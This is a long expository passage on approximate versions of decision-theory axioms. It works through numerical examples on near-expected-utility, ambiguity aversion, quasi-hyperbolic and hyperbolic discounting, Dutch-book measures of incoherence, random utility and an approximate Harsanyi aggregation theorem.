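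For example, suppose that someone thinks rain and dry weather equally likely but enjoys being paid on dry days. They value an act at its average payment plus a bonus, which is a quarter of the amount by which the dry payment exceeds the rainy one, up to a maximum of $2. The bonus for a mixture always lies between the bonuses for its two parts, so it differs from their average by at most $1. This person satisfies the axiom with ε = 1. The act (0, 20) is worth $12 to them, and doubling gives

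u(0, 40)/2 = 11, u(0, 80)/4 = 10.50, u(0, 160)/8 = 10.25,

and so on down to 10, the expected payment with equal probabilities. The distance is $2, exactly 2ε. Any other probabilities would miss by an amount that grows without limit as the stakes rise, so no bound smaller than 2ε holds in general.

### Why large stakes decide the matter

Chambers and Echenique's general theorem lets the tolerance vary. It requires a number Θ such that, for all acts x and y and every n,

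φ(x,y) + ½φ(2x,2y) + ¼φ(4x,4y) + … + 2⁻ⁿφ(2ⁿx,2ⁿy) ≤ Θ.

The distance from u to v is then at most the sum Θ. Each term in the sum is the violation at 2ⁱ times the original stakes, divided by 2ⁱ. A violation that stays at $1 therefore contributes half as much with each doubling of the stakes. If the violation doubles along with the stakes, every term is the same size and the sum grows without limit.

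In Chambers and Echenique's theorem, φ(x,y) can never exceed Θ, because it is the first term of the sum. This condition is stricter than their description of the theorem, which is that it concerns violations that grow more slowly than the stakes. The method still works when violations keep growing less than proportionally, but the bound then depends on the size of the act. Themistocles Rassias proved a result of this kind for the additive equation in 1978, assuming a violation of at most ε(|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ) with p below 1. *On stability of additive mappings* (Gajda, 1991) gives the distance as at most 2ε/(2 − 2ᵖ) times |x|ᵖ. With p = ½ and ε = 0.1, this bound is $3.41 at stakes of $100 and $34.10 at stakes of $10,000, so it grows in dollars but falls from 3.4% of the stakes to 0.34%. According to *Conditional stability of the homomorphism equation*, Găvruta replaced the powers with a general function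 φ(x,y) in 1994. Chambers and Echenique's theorem has the same form.

Gajda also showed that the result fails at p = 1, when violations grow in proportion to the stakes. For example, the function f(x) = x log₂ x violates additivity by at most x + y for positive x and y, but f(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ equals f(x) + nx, which increases by x at every doubling and so does not converge.

Assumptions about small stakes matter much less. *Asymptotic stability of the Cauchy and Jensen functional equations* (2016) derives stability everywhere from near-additivity at large values alone. A simple version of the argument assumes that f(x+y) is within ε of f(x) + f(y) whenever at least one of the two amounts is large. For small x and y, choose a large z. Then f(x+y) + f(z) is within ε of f(x+y+z), which is within ε of f(x) + f(y+z), which is within ε of f(x) + f(y) + f(z). Cancelling f(z) shows that f(x+y) is within 3ε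 of f(x) + f(y) for small amounts too.

### Ambiguity aversion

Many people dislike betting when they do not know the probabilities. Suppose someone believes only that the probability of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6, and values each act at its lowest expected payment over that range. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for such preferences, known as maxmin expected utility, in 1989. The act (10, 0), which pays $10 if it rains and nothing otherwise, is worth $4, because the probability of rain could be as low as 0.4. The act (0, 10), which pays $10 only if it does not rain, is also worth $4, because the probability of rain could be as high as 0.6. Their even mixture pays $5 in either state, so it is worth $5, which is $1 more than the average value of the two acts.

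At a thousand times the stakes, the two acts are worth $4,000 each and the mixture is worth $5,000, so the gap is $1,000. Every term of the sum is 1, so the sum has no limit. The doubling method still produces a limit, because u(2x)/2 always equals u(x), but that limit is u, which is not additive.

No other method could find an expected payment close to the person's valuations. If the probability of rain is q, the expected payments of (s, 0) and (0, s) are qs and (1−q)s, but the person values each act at 0.4s. The two errors add up to at least 0.2s, so one of them is at least 0.1s. Suppose an adviser uses q = 0.5 and recommends (10, 0) over a sure $4.50. The person values (10, 0) at only $4, so by their own valuation they lose 50 cents if they follow the advice. At a thousand times the stakes, they lose $500.

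The result is different when the stakes are capped. This person's valuation is the average payment minus a tenth of the difference between the two payments. If no payment exceeds $100, the valuation is never more than $10 from the average, and the largest violation of independence is also $10. With capped stakes, therefore, maxmin preferences are no further from expected utility than one would expect from their violations of independence.

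Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms require independence only for mixtures with a constant act. For example, mixing (10, 0), which is worth $4, evenly with a sure $10 gives (10, 5), which is worth $7, halfway between $4 and $10. This restricted axiom is weaker than independence but holds exactly, so it is not an approximate version of independence.

*A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) represents the same kind of doubt differently. The person assigns weights to the possible probabilities, calculates an act's expected payment under each, applies a function f to each result, and takes the weighted average. The person is averse to ambiguity if f is concave and likes it if f is convex. If f is a straight line, only the average probability matters, as in expected utility.

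Chambers and Echenique consider f(z) = z − e^(−z), which is concave, and f(z) = √(1+z²), which is convex. Both become nearly straight for large z. With either function, utility stays within 1 of the expected payment under the average probability. Suppose the person gives equal weight to a 40% and a 60% chance of rain. With the concave f, (10, 0) and (0, 10) each have utility 4.990, and their equal mixture (5, 5) has utility 4.993. For bets of this form, the gap between the mixture's utility and that of each bet peaks at about 0.011 when the stakes are near $4, then shrinks toward zero as the stakes grow.

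A small change to f reverses the conclusion. With f(z) = −e^(−z), a person with the same beliefs finds a $1 bet on rain as good as 49.5 cents for sure, compared with 49.8 cents for f(z) = z − e^(−z). The two people would be hard to tell apart in an experiment with $1 bets. But at $1,000, the first person values the bet at $400.69, and the second at almost exactly $500. For the first person, raising the stakes a thousandfold has the same effect as a thousandfold increase in ambiguity aversion, and Klibanoff and colleagues note that maxmin is the limiting case of infinite aversion. Chambers and Echenique's point is that behaviour at high stakes determines whether an expected utility approximation exists, not that people become neutral towards ambiguity when the stakes are high.

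They also relax uncertainty aversion. Under this axiom, if two acts are each at least as good as a sure payment c, so is a mixture of them. If the mixture may fall short of c by up to ε, some utility that satisfies the exact axiom lies within dε of the person's own, where d is the number of states. The proof adds acts to a mixture one at a time. Combining them in halves instead, as for lotteries, lowers the bound to ⌈log₂ d⌉ε.

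### Homothetic preferences

Maxmin preferences are homothetic, which means multiplying two acts by the same positive number never changes which one the person prefers. Chambers and Echenique show that if a homothetic preference satisfies the conditions of their general theorem, u and v are identical, no matter how large Θ is.

For homothetic preferences, assuming that violations of independence stay below a fixed Θ is as strong as assuming exact independence, even though it looks weaker. The violations grow in proportion to the stakes. A person who violates independence by one cent at some pair of acts violates it by $10,000 when the stakes are multiplied by a million, and by more than Θ when the stakes are high enough.

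Relaxing homotheticity can also admit no new preferences. Chambers and Echenique consider a preference for which u(λx) differs from λu(x) by at most a constant M for all acts x and all multipliers λ. This condition forces u to be homogeneous, meaning that u(λx) = λu(x), although they conclude only that some homogeneous utility lies as close to u as one likes. To see why, suppose that M is $1 and that u(2x) is one cent more than 2u(x). Then u(2,000x) would have to be within $1 of both 1,000u(2x) and 2,000u(x), which is impossible because they are $10 apart.

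### Payments at different dates

For choices over time, Chambers and Echenique consider someone for whom a payment of X at date t is worth X·d(t), where d is a discount factor with d(0) = 1. Dates are whole numbers, such as numbers of months. Under exponential discounting, d(t) = γᵗ for some number γ. The axiom behind exponential discounting is stationarity, which requires that someone who is indifferent between X at date t and Y at date s+t remains indifferent when both payments are moved earlier by t, to X now and Y at date s.

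The relaxed axiom, δ-stationarity, allows a correction to the later payment, so that X now is as good as Y·δ(s,t) at date s. Substituting the discount factor gives

δ(s,t) = d(s+t) / (d(s)d(t)).

Taking logarithms turns this into the additive equation with an error. If g = log d, then g(s+t) − g(s) − g(t) = log δ(s,t), and doubling works as before, with time in place of money. The limit of g(2ⁿt)/2ⁿ is additive, so it has the form t log γ. Chambers and Echenique conclude that log d(t) stays within Θ of t log γ at every date, where Θ bounds the sum

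½|log δ(t,t)| + ¼|log δ(2t,2t)| + ⅛|log δ(4t,4t)| + …

for all t. If δ always lies between 1/(1+ε) and 1+ε, the distance is at most ε. The weights add up to 1, so the proof actually gives the slightly smaller bound log(1+ε).

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting multiplies the value of every future payment by an extra factor β, so d(t) = βγᵗ for every date after the present. With β = 0.7, δ(s,t) is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, for all positive s and t. The bound log(1+ε) is then |log 0.7| ≈ 0.36, which is exactly the distance between log d(t) and log γᵗ at every future date.

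A logarithmic distance of 0.36 is still a 30% difference in value. Suppose γ is 0.99 per month. An adviser who discounts by γᵗ values $100 next month at $99 and recommends it over $98 today. The person values it at $69.30, so they lose about 29% by following the advice. The loss cannot exceed 30%, and it is zero if both payments are in the future, because β then cancels.

Hyperbolic discounting uses d(t) = 1/(1+kt) with a positive k. Here

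δ(t,t) = (1+kt)²/(1+2kt),

which grows without limit as t increases. Its logarithm grows slowly enough for the sum to converge at each date, but the total at date t is log(1+kt), so no single Θ covers all dates. The doubling method gives γ = 1, which means no discounting at all. With k = 0.1 per month, the person values $100 in 90 months at $10, while the supposed approximation values it at $100. Other exponentials do no better in the long run. If we choose γ so that the two agree at ten months, where both give 0.5, the exponential factor at 90 months is about 0.002 and the hyperbolic one is 0.1, a ratio of 51.

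The comparison between the two models reverses over a short horizon. For the first ten months, an exponential with γ = 0.929 stays within 0.043 of the hyperbolic factor in logarithms, while the best exponential for the quasi-hyperbolic person misses by 0.29. So over a period that an experiment might cover, the hyperbolic model is nearly seven times closer to an exponential, even though its distance from every exponential eventually grows without limit.

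Chambers and Echenique also treat continuous time, with an upper limit on rewards and an error measured in waiting time. Suppose that the largest reward at date t is as good as some smaller reward now. If both are delayed by Δ, a change of at most ε in the date of the largest reward must restore indifference. Under a further axiom, a delay of Δ lowers the logarithm of a payment's present value by at most λΔ. The logarithm of present value is then within λε of a stationary model, though not necessarily an exponential one. With ε of one week and λ of 0.01 per week, the error is at most about 1% of present value. The hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.1 fails the first axiom for every ε. This person values $100 in 10 months the same as $50 now, but to match $50 in 10 months, the $100 must come in 30 months. That is 10 months later than stationarity implies, and the discrepancy grows with the delays.

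### A relaxation that forces exponential discounting

In another axiom, Chambers and Echenique measure the failure of stationarity by a payment W at date s+t whose present value equals δ(s,t) − 1. The axiom requires |W| ≤ Θ for all s and t. They show that a discount factor satisfying this axiom must be exactly exponential if it falls steadily to zero.

Writing f = 1/d turns the axiom into |f(s+t) − f(s)f(t)| ≤ Θ. Baker, Lawrence and Zorzitto (1979), in *The stability of the equation f(x+y)=f(x)f(y)*, proved that this equation is superstable on a vector space: f is either bounded or exactly exponential. The idea behind such results is to bring in a third date r and expand f(s+t+r) in two ways. It is within Θ of f(s+t)f(r). It is also within Θ of f(s)f(t+r), which is within f(s)Θ of f(s)f(t)f(r). Therefore

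f(r) · |f(s+t) − f(s)f(t)| ≤ (2 + f(s))Θ.

Since d falls to zero, f(r) grows without limit while the right-hand side stays fixed, so the difference on the left must be zero.

Batko (2014), in *Stability of the Exponential Functional Equation in Riesz Algebras*, quotes a later version by Baker that covers whole-number dates and shows that f either never exceeds (1 + √(1+4Θ))/2 or is exactly exponential. With Θ = 1, this threshold is about 1.62, so a discount factor that drops below 0.618 at any date must be exactly exponential.

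The reason is that Θ limits a payment at date s+t, whose present value shrinks to zero as s+t grows. The axiom amounts to |δ(s,t) − 1| ≤ Θd(s+t), so it permits almost no departure from stationarity at long delays. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter violates it for every Θ, because δ stays at 1/β however far away the payments are. This holds even if β is 0.999, when log d(t) is always within about 0.001 of the log of an exponential discount function. Ger and Semrl (1996), in *The stability of the exponential equation*, report that superstability disappears when one asks the question about exponential functions more naturally, and that the distance to the nearest exponential function then shrinks to zero with the tolerance. δ-stationarity, which requires the ratio δ to stay close to 1, has the same effect for discount factors.

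## Nearly coherent probabilities and limited betting losses

A person's probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. People's stated probabilities often do not, and bets can measure how far off they are. The most an opponent can be sure to win from someone, per unit staked, equals the distance from that person's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. This holds for any number of events and at any stakes, so it does not involve the logarithm that appeared for lotteries or require the very large bets of the doubling method.

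### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose someone names a betting rate for each of several events. A rate of 0.6 on an event A means they will buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if A happens. An opponent then chooses how many tickets on each event to buy or sell. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that the opponent can find a combination of trades, called a Dutch book, that makes the person lose whatever happens, unless the rates are the probabilities of a single probability distribution. If they are, no Dutch book exists. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, state the theorem for any bounded quantity, with expected values in place of probabilities.

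For example, suppose someone's rates are 0.6 on A and 0.5 on not-A. The opponent sells them one ticket of each kind for $1.10 in total. Exactly one ticket pays $1, so the person is certain to lose 10 cents on two tickets, or 0.05 per unit staked. The nearest coherent rates are 0.55 and 0.45, each of which differs from the stated rate by 0.05, the same as the loss per unit staked.

### Why the loss equals the distance

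Let the events be A₁, …, Aₙ and the rates p₁, …, pₙ. Let αᵢ be the number of tickets on Aᵢ that the person buys, with a negative number for sales. The opponent chooses these stakes, subject to |α₁| + … + |αₙ| ≤ 1, to maximize the person's smallest possible loss.

An average of losses is never below the smallest one, so the smallest loss over all states of the world is also the smallest expected loss over all probability distributions. If a distribution gives the events probabilities q₁, …, qₙ, the expected loss is α₁(p₁−q₁) + … + αₙ(pₙ−qₙ). The largest sure loss is therefore

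max over α of (min over q of Σ αᵢ(pᵢ−qᵢ)).

We can read this as a game in which the opponent chooses the stakes α and then another player, who wants the loss to be small, chooses the coherent probabilities q. Both choose from closed, bounded, convex sets, and the payoff is linear in each choice, so by the minimax theorem the order of play does not change the amount won under best play. If q is chosen first, the opponent does best to put the whole unit on the event whose rate is furthest from q, and wins max |pᵢ−qᵢ|. The other player therefore chooses q to minimize this gap, and the minimum is the distance from p to the nearest coherent probabilities.

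We can prove one half of the equality without the minimax theorem. If the rates are within 0.05 of some coherent q, the person's expected loss under q is at most 0.05 per ticket, so they cannot lose more than that in every state. The theorem gives the other half, that an opponent can win an amount equal to the distance.

In *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior*, Nascimento (2023) proves a more general equality in which the limit applies to the largest single stake instead of the total. The opponent can then bet a full unit on every event, so the matching distance is the sum of the corrections to all the rates, which is 0.1 in the example. The bound of ε/2 for Harsanyi's theorem comes from a similar minimax argument.

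### Degrees of incoherence

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, give two other ways to put a sure loss on a common scale. They treat each bet as an investment by both sides. When a person buys a $1 ticket for 60 cents, the person puts in 60 cents and the opponent puts in 40. Dividing the sure loss by what the person puts in gives a rate of loss, and dividing it by what the opponent puts in gives a rate of profit.

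The table applies four measures to four people. Each person has named rates for a set of events, exactly one of which will happen. In each case, the opponent chooses the stakes that make the ratio largest.

| Sure loss divided by | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.5 on each of 3 events | 0.02 on each of 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of tickets | 0.05 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.01 |
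| Most tickets on one event | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| What the person puts in | 0.091 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.50 |
| What the opponent puts in | 0.111 | 0.429 | 0.333 | 0.010 |

The two people with three events both have rates that sum to 1.5, and three of the measures give them the same score. But Schervish and colleagues show that an opponent's rate of profit is 3/7 against the person with rates 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, and 1/3 against the other. To get 3/7, the opponent sells only the first two tickets, which guarantees a gain of 30 cents on an outlay of 70 cents. Selling the third ticket as well would raise the gain to 50 cents, but the opponent would have to put up another 80 cents for the extra 20.

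The two measures can also rank people in opposite orders. Suppose a racegoer gives each of 100 horses in a race a rate of 0.02. By the total-ticket measure, the racegoer is five times closer to coherence than the person with rates of 0.6 and 0.5, because no rate needs to change by more than 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the other person. By the largest-stake measure, the racegoer is ten times further away, because one ticket on every horse costs $2 and returns $1, a loss of $1 compared with $0.10. The total-ticket measure is suited to finding the largest error in any one probability, and the largest-stake measure to finding how much money many small errors can lose together.

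The total-ticket measure also does not reflect how widespread the incoherence is. Someone with rates of 0.6 for heads and 0.5 for tails scores 0.05 whether they make this mistake on one coin or on each of ten. The largest-stake measure rises from 0.1 for one coin to 1 for ten.

### Pooling opinions

A group that consults several experts often uses a weighted average of their probabilities. Nascimento relaxes the Pareto condition so that, if every expert expects a payoff f to be at least as good as a payoff g, the group's expectation of f may fall short of its expectation of g by at most ε/2 times the oscillation of f − g. Nascimento proves that a group satisfies this condition exactly when its probabilities differ from some weighted average of the experts' by at most ε in total.

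For example, suppose one forecaster gives rain, dry weather and snow probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and another gives them 1/3, 2/3 and 0. If the group gives each kind of weather 1/3, its probabilities differ from any average of the forecasts by at least 2/3 in total, because every such average gives snow probability 0. This is a large breach, since the total difference between two probability distributions is at most 2.

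A group that uses 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 instead is only 0.04 away from the equal average. A bet that wins $1 if it does not snow and loses $1 if it does is worth $1 to both forecasters and 96 cents to the group. Equivalently, the group gives 98% weight to the average forecast and 2% to an outside opinion that it will certainly snow. Christian Genest studied pools of this form in 1984, and Nascimento characterises them by a stricter relaxation of the Pareto condition.

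These conditions are hard to check because they concern every possible payoff. But if everyone's probabilities allow events to be divided into ever less likely parts, checking single events is enough. The group then meets the bound exactly when its probability for each event is at most ε/2 above the highest expert probability. Applying this to the event's complement shows that the group's probability is also at most ε/2 below the lowest expert probability.

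A related result concerns disagreement among the individuals. Economists often assume a common prior, meaning that people would have the same probabilities if they had the same information. Without one, there is a bet from which everyone involved expects to gain. Ziv Hellman's *Almost common priors* (2013) gives the approximate version for finitely many states. As Nascimento describes it, the players' priors are within ε of each other, on a suitable definition of distance, if and only if no bet offers every player an expected gain above ε. In the simplest case, Ann gives rain a probability of 0.55, Bob gives it 0.50, and neither has private information. If Ann buys a ticket from Bob for 52.5 cents that pays $1 if it rains, each expects to gain 2.5 cents.

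### Random choice

The same method applies to people whose choices vary from one occasion to the next. In the random utility model, a person draws a ranking at random each time and picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found the axiom that characterises this model. For any list of choices, with repetitions allowed, the sum of their probabilities must not exceed the largest number of choices on the list that a single ranking would produce.

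Nascimento takes an example from McFadden and Richter with four options, A to D. On menus of one, two or four options, the person picks each with equal probability. On menus of three, they pick the alphabetically first option with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.3. Now consider six choices:

- A from {A, B, C}, with probability 0.4
- A from {A, B, D}, with probability 0.4
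- B from {A, B}, with probability 0.5
- B, C and D from {A, B, C, D}, with probability 0.25 each

No random utility model fits these probabilities, because they sum to 2.05 and no ranking produces more than two of the choices. A ranking with A on top produces only the two choices of A. Any other ranking produces one choice from the menu of four and at most one of the first three choices on the list.

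Nascimento's relaxed axiom allows the sum to exceed the limit by ε/2 times the difference between the most and fewest times any choice appears on the list. Here this difference is 1, since some choices appear once and others not at all, so an excess of 0.05 requires ε to be at least 0.1. Nascimento proves that the relaxed axiom holds exactly when the choice probabilities are within a total distance of ε of some random utility model. For this example, Nascimento finds a model at a distance of 0.1, summed over all 32 choice probabilities. The model with equal probabilities on every menu is more than five times as far away, at 8/15.

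The relaxed axiom still rules out outright reversals. Someone who always picks A from one menu that includes B, and always picks B from another that includes A, violates it for every ε below 2.

### When only simple bets are small

The equality between loss and distance assumes a limit on what an opponent can win from any combination of tickets, however complicated. Suppose we have checked only the simplest combinations. If A and B cannot both happen, the rates should satisfy f(A) + f(B) = f(A∪B), where A∪B is the event that A or B happens. If the two sides differ by Δ, an opponent can win Δ by trading one ticket on each of the three events. The question is whether a small limit on the winnings from these simple bets keeps all the rates close to additive ones.

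Adding up the rates of the smallest events may not give a probability distribution close to the original rates. Suppose that the racegoer's rate for any group of k horses is k/100 + 0.01, except that it is 0 for no horses and 1 for all 100. Additivity never fails by more than 0.02, and every rate is within 0.01 of a true probability distribution. But the rates for single horses add up to 2, so a measure built from them would give the whole field twice its correct value. The errors add up because each one counts in full, whereas for lotteries each was weighted by a probability, which kept the total small.

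Nigel Kalton and James Roberts nevertheless proved that some additive function always lies within KΔ of f, where K does not depend on the number of events. Their value for K was 44.5, which Bondarenko, Prymak and Radchenko later reduced to 38.8. The best value now known is 18.70835, which Ho and Kania proved in *A New Bound for the Kalton-Roberts Constant* (2026). Gnacik, Guzik and Kania showed in *Approximate modularity* (2020) that K cannot be below 3.

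The proof begins by subtracting the nearest additive function from f. Let M be the largest size of the remainder, and suppose for simplicity that we have N events at which the remainder equals M, with so little overlap that no state belongs to more than about 10% of them. Cut each event into four pieces, and reassemble the pieces into N/3 new events, each made of twelve pieces that do not overlap. An expander graph, a sparse network in which every small group of nodes has many neighbours, shows how to do this. Cutting an event costs at most 3Δ. Joining twelve pieces costs at most 11Δ, or 11Δ/3 for each original event. The remainder at each new event is at most M, so

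NM ≤ NM/3 + N(3 + 11/3)Δ,

which gives M ≤ 10Δ. The number of states does not matter. The actual constant is larger because the events with the largest remainder may overlap too much. Ho and Kania reduce the overlap by taking intersections, and each intersection can add an error of 2Δ.

The additive function may take negative values, so it need not be a probability. If the rates lie between 0 and 1 and the sure event has rate 1, removing the negative part and rescaling the rest to a total of 1 gives a probability and at most triples the distance from the rates. With Δ = 0.0001, the rates are within about 0.006 of coherent probabilities. With the racegoer's Δ of 0.02, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, although the true distance is only 0.01.

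### Why being nearly coherent might matter

Nobody can make all their probabilities coherent, since that would require giving probability 1 to every logical truth, however complex. If coherence is the norm, why should it matter how far people fall short of it?

Julia Staffel answers in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that we should first identify what coherence is good for, and then show that people get more of that benefit as they approach coherence. One possible benefit is accuracy. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between each probability and the truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The rates 0.6 and 0.5 score 0.41 if A is true and 0.61 if it is false. The nearest coherent rates, 0.55 and 0.45, score 0.405 and 0.605, so they are more accurate by 0.005 either way. Moving halfway, to 0.575 and 0.475, lowers the score by 0.00375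 and halves the sure betting loss.

The improvement of 0.005 also equals the squared distance between the two pairs of rates (0.05² + 0.05²). In general, under the Brier score, the largest gain in accuracy that a person can guarantee by changing their probabilities equals the squared distance to the nearest coherent ones.

However, a less incoherent person can still be less accurate. If A is true, someone with rates of 0.30 and 0.72 is closer to coherence but scores about 1.01, much worse than 0.41. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, De Bona and Staffel (2017) therefore claim only that certain ways of becoming less incoherent guarantee an improvement in accuracy. One of these is moving straight towards the nearest coherent probabilities.

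Staffel also counts a smaller sure betting loss as a practical benefit. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, objects that the size of the sure loss is a poor measure of how well probabilities guide action. Suppose someone knows a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, but gives both heads and tails a probability of 0.2. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, while the true chances are 0.2 and 0.8. Moving halfway towards either pair reduces the sure loss from 0.3 to 0.15 per unit staked. But the expected Brier score, calculated from the true chances, is 0.545 halfway to 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.41 halfway to the true chances, where a lower score is better.

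The wrong move can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose that the person must choose between an option worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and another worth −1 if it lands heads and 6 if it lands tails. If they use their probability of 0.2 for heads, they take the second option, which has an expected value of 4.6. If they raise that probability to 0.5, they take the first, which has an expected value of 3.8 when heads has a probability of 0.2. Konek's objection shows that the sure loss is not a general measure of practical value, but it does not show that incoherence is harmless. Staffel does not claim that people should always move to the nearest coherent probabilities when their evidence favours others.

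Konek proposes to repair the argument by measuring how far choices based on a probability fall short of the best ones, averaged over the decisions the person might face. Under mild assumptions, this measure is, like the Brier score, a strictly proper scoring rule, so anyone with coherent probabilities expects their own to score best. If the rules for accuracy and practical value are similar enough, someone with incoherent probabilities can always move towards coherence in a way that is sure to improve both. The Brier and logarithmic scores are similar enough, but the logarithmic and spherical scores are not. For someone with probabilities of 0.9 for an event and 0.2 for its negation, no move towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both of those scores. The repaired argument therefore depends on the assumption that the two rules are similar enough, which Konek does not fully defend.

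Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, argues that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent person more or less coherent depending on what they observe. To illustrate, suppose a person again has rates of 0.6 on A and 0.5 on not-A, and thinks a test has an 80% chance of a positive result if A is true, a 20% chance if it is false, and a 50% chance overall. Applying Bayes' rule to each rate after a positive result gives 0.96 and 0.20, which are 0.08 from coherence. After a negative result, it gives 0.24 and 0.80, which are only 0.02 from coherence. Babic concludes that comparisons of rationality among incoherent people depend too much on luck.

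Bayes' rule is still of some use to an incoherent bettor. Suppose that someone's rates on three horses are 0.3 each, and they must also set a rate for a bet on the second horse that is called off if the first wins. The usual formula gives 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5. Schervish and colleagues prove that, when the rates sum to less than 1, adding a rate set this way never raises the profit that an opponent can guarantee as a share of their outlay. In this example, any rate between about 0.43 and 0.57 would also avoid raising it.

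## Harsanyi's theorem when the planner nearly respects unanimity

If a planner never breaches unanimity by more than ε, measured in the planner's own utility, that utility lies within ε/2 of a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities plus a constant. Nascimento proves this for any finite number of individuals. If ε is the worst breach, no such sum with nonnegative weights is closer than ε/2. The size of the violation therefore determines the distance exactly, as it does for betting losses.

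### A planner who cares slightly about equality

The planner in the earlier example gives Ann a weight of 0.4 and Bob a weight of 0.6, and Ann and Bob each value a banana at 1 and a coconut at 0. A planner with the same weights who slightly dislikes inequality might subtract 0.02 from the utility of each outcome in which only one person gets a banana. This planner's utility is then 0 if neither gets a banana, 0.38 if only Ann does, 0.58 if only Bob does and 1 if both do.

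This planner violates unanimity by preferring one of two coin tosses between which Ann and Bob are both indifferent. The first toss gives both people a banana or both a coconut, and the second gives a single banana to Ann or to Bob. Each person has a 50% chance of a banana in either toss, but the planner values the first at 0.50 and the second at 0.48. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject Pareto conditions on lotteries.

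The utilitarian aggregator 0.4u_A + 0.6u_B − 0.01 assigns −0.01, 0.39, 0.59 and 0.99 to the four outcomes, each of which differs from the planner's utility by exactly 0.01. No aggregator has a smaller maximum difference, because every aggregator gives the two coin tosses the same value, while the planner's values for them are 0.02 apart. Any aggregator's value for at least one of the tosses must therefore differ from the planner's by at least 0.01.

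Nascimento relaxes two Pareto conditions. Under ε-Pareto Indifference, if every individual is indifferent between x and y, then the planner's utilities u₀(x) and u₀(y) differ by at most ε. Under ε-Semistrong Pareto, if u_i(x) ≥ u_i(y) for every individual i, then u₀(x) ≥ u₀(y) − ε. The planner may then prefer y to x even when everyone finds x at least as good, but by at most ε.

One can test the limit by asking the planner to compare two lotteries, without asking how strongly the planner prefers anything. Suppose ε is 0.02 and the utilities of a good and a bad option differ by 1. The first lottery yields x with probability 50/51 and the good option otherwise. The second yields y with probability 50/51 and the bad option otherwise. The planner finds the first at least as good exactly when u₀(x) ≥ u₀(y) − 0.02.

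Pareto Indifference allows negative weights, so a planner with utility u_A − 0.1u_B, who is spiteful toward Bob, satisfies it exactly. ε-Semistrong Pareto limits such spite. If Bob's coconut becomes a banana and nothing changes for Ann, the planner's utility falls by 0.1, so the condition holds only if ε is at least 0.1. The nearest aggregator with nonnegative weights is u_A − 0.05, at a distance of 0.05.

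### Why the distance is half the tolerance

Nascimento's Proposition 1 explains the factor of one half. Write the planner's utility as a weighted sum plus a residual e:

u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + e(x).

Suppose the oscillation of e is at most ε. If b is halfway between the highest and lowest values of e, then e is always within ε/2 of b, so adding b to the weighted sum gives an aggregator within ε/2 of u₀. Conversely, if some aggregator is within ε/2 of u₀, their difference has oscillation at most ε. For the planner who dislikes inequality, e is 0 at the equal outcomes and −0.02 at the unequal ones, so b is −0.01.

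It is easy to show that every planner close to an aggregator nearly respects unanimity. Let w be an aggregator with nonnegative weights that lies within ε/2 of u₀. If everyone finds x at least as good as y, then w(x) ≥ w(y), and so

u₀(x) ≥ w(x) − ε/2 ≥ w(y) − ε/2 ≥ u₀(y) − ε.

The converse is harder, because one has to find the weights.

### Finding the weights

Nascimento's Theorem 1 assumes that the options form a compact set and that all utilities are continuous, as they are for lotteries over finitely many prizes. It does not assume any Pareto condition. Consider all pairs in which every individual finds x at least as good as y, and let B be the largest value of u₀(y) − u₀(x) among them. The theorem states that some nonnegative weights leave a residual whose oscillation is exactly B. Together with Proposition 1, this gives the duality formula

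smallest distance from u₀ to an aggregator with nonnegative weights = B/2.

The proof can be read as a game between a critic, who picks a pair of options (x, y), and a defender, who picks nonnegative weights. The critic's payoff is

u₀(y) − u₀(x) + a₁[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + … + aₙ[uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)],

which equals e(y) − e(x).

If the defender moves first, the critic responds with the pair that maximizes e(y) − e(x) and wins that difference, which is the oscillation of e. The defender therefore chooses the weights that minimize the oscillation.

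If the critic moves first, they must pick a pair in which everyone finds x at least as good as y. If somebody preferred y, the defender could drive the payoff down without limit by increasing that person's weight. Given such a pair, the defender can do no better than to set all weights to zero. The payoff is then u₀(y) − u₀(x), so the critic wins B.

As in the betting game, the order of play does not matter, by the minimax theorem, so the smallest achievable oscillation equals B. In the banana example, the critic picks the two coin tosses and the defender picks 0.4 and 0.6.

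The remaining difficulty is that the weights have no upper limit, so the defender might approach the smallest oscillation only by letting them grow forever. This can happen only if the growing terms cancel one another, which requires some individuals' utilities to be combinations of the others'. Nascimento removes these redundant individuals, after which the weights stay bounded. This step needs a finite number of individuals.

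Three further theorems turn the formula into equivalences:

- Theorem 2 keeps the assumptions of compactness and continuity. The planner satisfies ε-Semistrong Pareto exactly when u₀ lies within ε/2 of an aggregator with nonnegative weights.
- Theorem 3 drops both assumptions, and requires only that the options form a convex set and that all utilities are affine. It therefore covers lotteries over infinitely many prizes. The proof applies Theorem 2 to finite collections of options, shows that the weights stay within fixed bounds as the collections grow, and takes a limit.
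- Theorem 4 concerns ε-Pareto Indifference, which holds exactly when u₀ lies within ε/2 of an aggregator whose weights may have any sign. The proof gives each individual an imaginary opposite with utility −u_i. The enlarged group agrees on a comparison only if all the original individuals are indifferent.

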